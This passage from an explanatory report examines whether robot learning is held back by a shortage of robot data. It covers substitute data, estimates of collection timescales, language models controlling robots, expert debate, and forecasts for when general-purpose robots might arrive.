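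GEN-1's pretraining set contains no robot data, so the model works around Goldberg's gap instead of filling it, which could still be enough. If each of the 6,015 tasks in EgoScale needed its own hour of robot data, the total would be about 6,000 hours, less than Physical Intelligence used for π0. It is unknown whether an hour would be enough for most of those tasks.

A newer model needs even less. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% average success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task and ten small updates to the model, success rose to 83%. Some demonstrations came from people using handheld grippers and others from a simulator, even though pretraining included no simulated data.

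Taken literally, though, "no longer limited by data" conflicts with Generalist's own scaling law, in which error keeps falling as data is added. The company has also kept collecting data. It would be more defensible to say that robot data no longer limits pretraining, at least for the kinds of task Generalist has shown.

### How close a substitute has to be

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that substitutes help least where they differ from the real robot. The title compares them to a spork, which replaces a fork and a spoon but is not very good as either. To use recordings of people, for example, a developer has to decide how a human hand corresponds to a gripper, and the correspondence holds only for motions that both can make. Levine expects more capable models to get better at distinguishing substitute data from robot data, so less of what they learn from the substitute will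 carry over to the robot. Hiding the differences from a model would weaken it. He therefore wants substitutes to supplement robot data, not replace it. Teleoperation avoids the mismatch because, as Potter notes, the data come from the robot that will do the work.

Jang gives the example of picking up a credit card from a table. A person slides a fingertip under the card's edge, while a robot with a simple gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side. More video of people using the fingertip method would not show the robot's method.

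Physical Intelligence's experiment supports Levine's view that robot data has to come first. But it counts against his expectation that better models will transfer less, because the model's representations of human and robot data moved closer together as pretraining grew. One reader of Levine's essay objected that tennis players build most of their skill through drills, so the useful question is how much practice at the real task a learner needs.

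GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data per task, after training on half a million hours of substitute data. That is hard to reconcile with the view that substitutes are only a supplement. It challenges Levine's point about mismatch less, because Generalist's substitute was unusually close to the real robot. The company says it shipped thousands of "robot hands" to new places to gather data, which suggests that people were using something very like the robot's own grippers. Results from GEN-1.5 suggest that wider transfer may be possible. In some cases, a robot copied a task after its cameras recorded a person doing it bare-handed, though Generalist gives no success rate for those attempts.

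## Do robots need that much data, and when could general-purpose robots arrive?

Based on his estimate of the data gap, Goldberg wrote that at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot trained on a "ChatGPT-sized" set of robot data would be available in 100,000 years. He meant this as an argument for a faster way to build such robots, not as a forecast, and he accepts that learning from data will eventually produce them.

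The 100,000-year figure assumes that robots need about as much data as language models did, that the data must come from robots, and that collection stays at about one data-year per calendar year. GEN-1 has already weakened the second assumption, because its pretraining included no robot data. The third is easy to check with arithmetic.

### What faster collection does to the date

Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of data a week in November 2025. At that rate, collecting 100,000 data-years would take about 1,700 years. If the weekly rate doubled every year, it would take about 10 years.

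| Starting rate | Rate stays constant | Rate doubles every two years | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 data-year a year, as Goldberg assumed | 100,000 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 100,000 hours a year, Scale AI's robot data | 8,800 years | 23 years | 13 years |
| 10,000 hours a week, Generalist's wearable capture | 1,700 years | 18 years | 10 years |

With exponential growth, the starting rate hardly matters. Goldberg's starting rate is about 60 times lower than Generalist's, but if the rate doubles every year, the difference adds only six years.

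Keeping up the doubling would be the hard part. After ten years, Generalist would need to collect about 10 million hours of data a week, full-time work for about 250,000 people. 易 reported that data collected without robots costs 100 to 300 yuan an hour. At that price, the 100,000 data-years would cost roughly 90 to 260 billion yuan. A large industry could afford that, but only if investors expected to earn it back from the robots.

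Evidence of growth this fast is limited. Generalist's published totals fit steady growth of 10,000 hours a week rather than repeated doubling. The largest robot-data training set grew from 10,000 hours in late 2024 to 32,000 in September 2026, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace, it would reach 100,000 data-years in about 17 years. But two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and the later dataset may include simulation.

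A large number of hours would not be enough without variety. *It Can Think* notes that more than four million robot arms were working in factories in 2023. If they all ran around the clock and their owners saved the recordings, they would produce 100,000 data-years in about nine days. Nobody expects those recordings to teach a robot to cook, because hours of welding and spot-painting would add very little variety.

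### Paxton's route to 0.7 years

In the same post, Chris Paxton worked out how long it would take to collect 2 trillion tokens of robot data, the size of the dataset behind the language model Llama 2. He counted only one useful token per video frame, at 10 frames a second:

- 2 trillion tokens ÷ 10 per second = 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 robot-years
- × 10 for downtime and useless footage, then rounded up = 70,000 robot-years
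- ÷ 1,000 robots working in parallel = 70 years
- ÷ 10 for simulation = 7 years
- ÷ 10 for human video = 0.7 years

Dividing the work among 1,000 robots is the safest step in the calculation, because it doesn't change how much data is needed. Paxton thinks running them for a year would probably cost about a billion dollars. China's 70-odd training centres may well have that many robots already. But the robots would have to do varied tasks in varied places, and Paxton doubts that laboratories or factories would provide enough variety.

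The divisors for simulation and human video rest on much weaker evidence. Paxton took his simulation ratio from an experiment that turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones. He first considered dividing by 100, then cautiously settled on 10. But generating that many simulated demonstrations does not show that each was worth as much as a real one.

Dividing by 10 twice also overstates the benefit. Each robot-year plus ten years of simulation and ten years of video makes 21 years of data, not 100. Dividing by 21 gives 3.3 years instead of 0.7. Paxton acknowledges assuming that the benefits of the two sources "stack". He adds that robots might need far more real data if the hard part turns out to be the physics of contact between a gripper and an object.

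His target is also out of date. Llama 3 was trained on more than seven times as many tokens as Llama 2, and matching it would take about 25 years with the corrected divisor. If each image held 200 useful tokens instead of one, it would take less than seven weeks. The calculation does show that a big, well-funded fleet could greatly shorten the timescale, but the result depends mostly on how many useful tokens each image is assumed to hold.

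### How much data is enough to start?

Levine told Patel that nobody knows how much data robots need. He thought they probably need as much experience as language models did, but he found it more useful to ask how much data a robot needs before it can do work that people want done. After that, the work produces more data, and a data flywheel can start.

Patel asked why Physical Intelligence did not hire 100 times as many operators. Levine replied that more of the same data would teach a robot more tasks, but that his company did not yet know which data would make it fast, robust and able to handle unusual situations. Patel also objected that chatbots are widely used but have not learned every job from their users. Levine answered that a robot's mistakes, such as a badly folded T-shirt, are easier to spot than a chatbot's wrong answers, which users may never notice.

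Robots may also need less data than the number of possible tasks suggests, because they can combine skills. One of Levine's laundry robots picked up two shirts by accident, started folding one and put the other back in the bin. Nobody had set out to collect data for that situation. This is only one anecdote, but if robots often combine skills this way, developers will not have to record every task separately.

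Most robot models also start with knowledge from text and images. According to Understanding AI, Google trained RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, on about 130,000 demonstrations that people recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. Researchers put a Coke can near photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did even though she appeared nowhere in the robot data.

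The robot was still clumsy. Even the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five commands a second, when a robot ideally needs around 50. So knowledge from the web helped it choose what to do, but helped much less with the movement itself. Even that help undermines the idea that robot data must match the text corpus. A robot model built on a large vision-language model already builds on Goldberg's 100,000 years' worth of reading, so its robot data only has to cover what that text doesn't.

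Epoch AI found that training the largest robot models for handling objects took about 1% as much computing power as training the largest AI models in other fields. The comparison uses trends as of August 2025, the latest on Epoch AI's page in early December 2026. Many of these robot models come from laboratories that train much bigger systems, so Epoch AI suspects that scarce data and hardware limits are holding them back. If so, developers could scale up quickly once they had more data. But the evidence that data is the main constraint comes from conversations with experts and public commentary, not experiments.

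Epoch AI counts all the training behind any part of a model that affects the robot's actions, including earlier training on text. If a frontier language model controlled a robot, all of the model's training would therefore count, and the computing gap would largely disappear.

### Language models at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, in September 2026. People soon used it to control a cheap robot arm, slicing cucumbers and painting the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions for other software to carry out, but Astra could specify the exact positions for the gripper.

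In their October 2026 paper on RoboHarness, Qu and colleagues connected an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to a robot without training it on any robot data. The model marks points on the camera image, and software tracks them in three dimensions. The model then specifies a geometric relation, such as a fingertip touching a marked point, and the software plans a motion to achieve it.

The model averaged 44.5% on ten simulated household tasks, with partial credit, compared with 34.8% for the best vision-language-action model tested. In the test with 100 objects, language models using RoboHarness picked up 68 to 86, compared with 61 for Faster-WAM, though their robot and scene were different from Faster-WAM's.

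These are striking results for a system with no robot data, but the household comparison had only five runs per task, and scores on the same task sometimes ranged from zero to full marks. The researchers also wrote out the steps for each task, because the language model tended to knock things over, fall or get stuck. They did not test the system on a physical robot.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models less help. Each model had five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid and could keep only its own notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

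The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Like RoboHarness, the test doesn't show whether the models would still succeed with real friction, sensor noise and wear.

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, had GPT-6.2 Astra control a physical two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

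Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports less encouraging results from another real-robot benchmark. On the hardest tasks, the best language model fully completed one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but these results show robots doing poorly.

None of this proves that OpenAI's models learned to control robots without robot data. GPT-6.2 Astra does far better with robots than one would expect from its coding scores. Playground believes AI companies are now training their models specifically for robots, but it cannot tell from public results what that training involves.

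Other software may also supply some of the skill. Before Astra's release, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a pretrained controller. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired Astra with π0.5, which did learn from robot data, and reached 48% on a set of gripper tasks. Astra struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers by itself.

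The models are also slow. Astra had to pause for seconds between movements, and it is far too large to run on a robot. Roboticists who spoke to Williams disagreed about whether such models would eventually replace specialised ones. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 benchmarks and on real robots, and concluded that it was largely competent but not yet practical.

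### Goldberg's remedy

Goldberg wants companies to combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering" instead of waiting for a huge dataset. By this he means algorithms based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one part at a time. The combination could make a robot reliable enough to sell for a narrow job. The robot would then collect data as it worked, which would help it learn related jobs.

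He gives two examples. Remote operators help Waymo's robot taxis in unfamiliar situations, and data from the taxis has helped them learn to merge on highways. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Data from sorting helped Ambi develop machines that stack packages.

Ambi took four years to collect its 22 data-years, or 5.5 a year. At that pace, collecting 100,000 data-years would take about 18,000 years, so Goldberg's plan depends on rapid growth. It also depends on each job leading to the next. Package sorting has led to stacking, but it's not clear what sequence of paying jobs would lead from there to cooking dinner.

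Waymo's success suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. As Understanding AI points out, Tesla collects far more driving data through its customers' cars, yet Waymo is well ahead in robotaxis. A car can reach a certain level from recordings of people driving, but then it has to learn from its own mistakes. Waymo's cars did so over tens of millions of miles with safety drivers. Robots that handle objects may need the same kind of practice, which recorded human demonstrations cannot provide.

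### Will data "solve" robotics?

Goldberg moderated a debate on this question in May 2025 at ICRA, a major robotics conference. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes the debate.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for using data to train robots. Rus said that physics provides clean models in controlled settings, but their assumptions fail elsewhere. Nobody can write equations that cover folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began recovering from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

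Aude Billard of EPFL objected that a robot trained only on more data could still be brittle, because real-world robot data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT added that without models, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with models, and gave examples of robots that had learned from raw data alone and failed in unusual cases that a physics-based model could have predicted.

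Since then, robots have learned more from data than some experts expected. A roboticist who devised a set of household challenges for humanoids said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without a sense of touch. He had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but hundreds of video demonstrations were enough.

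That only partly answers Billard, because if tasks vary endlessly, collecting hundreds of demonstrations for each one would be a huge burden. RoboHarness seems closer to Garg's position, because the language model's knowledge comes from data while conventional software handles the geometry. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton sides with data "eventually", but he expects human demonstrations to run out and robots to start collecting their own.

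### Forecasts and robots at work in late 2026

The forecasts differ partly because they describe different achievements.

| Forecaster | Made in | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 2025 | A robot does something people want done, well enough for real use | ideally one or two years; under ten is "very realistic" |
| Levine | 2025 | A robot runs a house as well as a human housekeeper | about 2030 (median) |
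| Goldberg | 2025 | General-purpose robots are common | no date; he hopes he will "get to see it" |
| Tedrake | 2025 | Researchers "solve" robotics | may take decades |
| Playground | November 2026 | A language model finishes nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark | November 2027, if recent progress continues |

Levine's estimate of 2030 is the only one for a robot that most people would call general-purpose. He meant a robot that could take instructions such as having dinner ready at six and doing the laundry on Saturdays, then keep working for months. He named a year only after Patel pressed him for one, and said it depended on some luck and a few unanswered research questions.

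Patel pointed out that Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and that they were only now in real use. Levine replied that AI now understands its surroundings far better, and that household mistakes are usually less serious, so a robot can learn from breaking a plate in a way that a car can't safely learn from crashing. His argument about mistakes is strong for dishes and laundry, but weaker for a hot stove or a house with a toddler.

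Playground's forecast is much narrower and is based on only three months of progress, much of it from two models released eight days apart. If progress returns to its two-year trend, Playground expects models to complete only about a quarter of the hardest tasks by November 2027.

Companies are beginning to try general-purpose models in real workplaces. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a factory's parts and layout are far more predictable than a home's. The result comes close to Levine's first milestone but provides little evidence about his second.

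A 96% success rate is also lower than it sounds for housework. A robot that succeeded at each step of a 20-step chore 96% of the time would finish without a mistake only 44% of the time. It could complete the chore far more often by noticing and fixing its errors, as Levine's laundry robot did with the extra shirt. Many humanoids are still collecting data in training centres instead of doing paid work.
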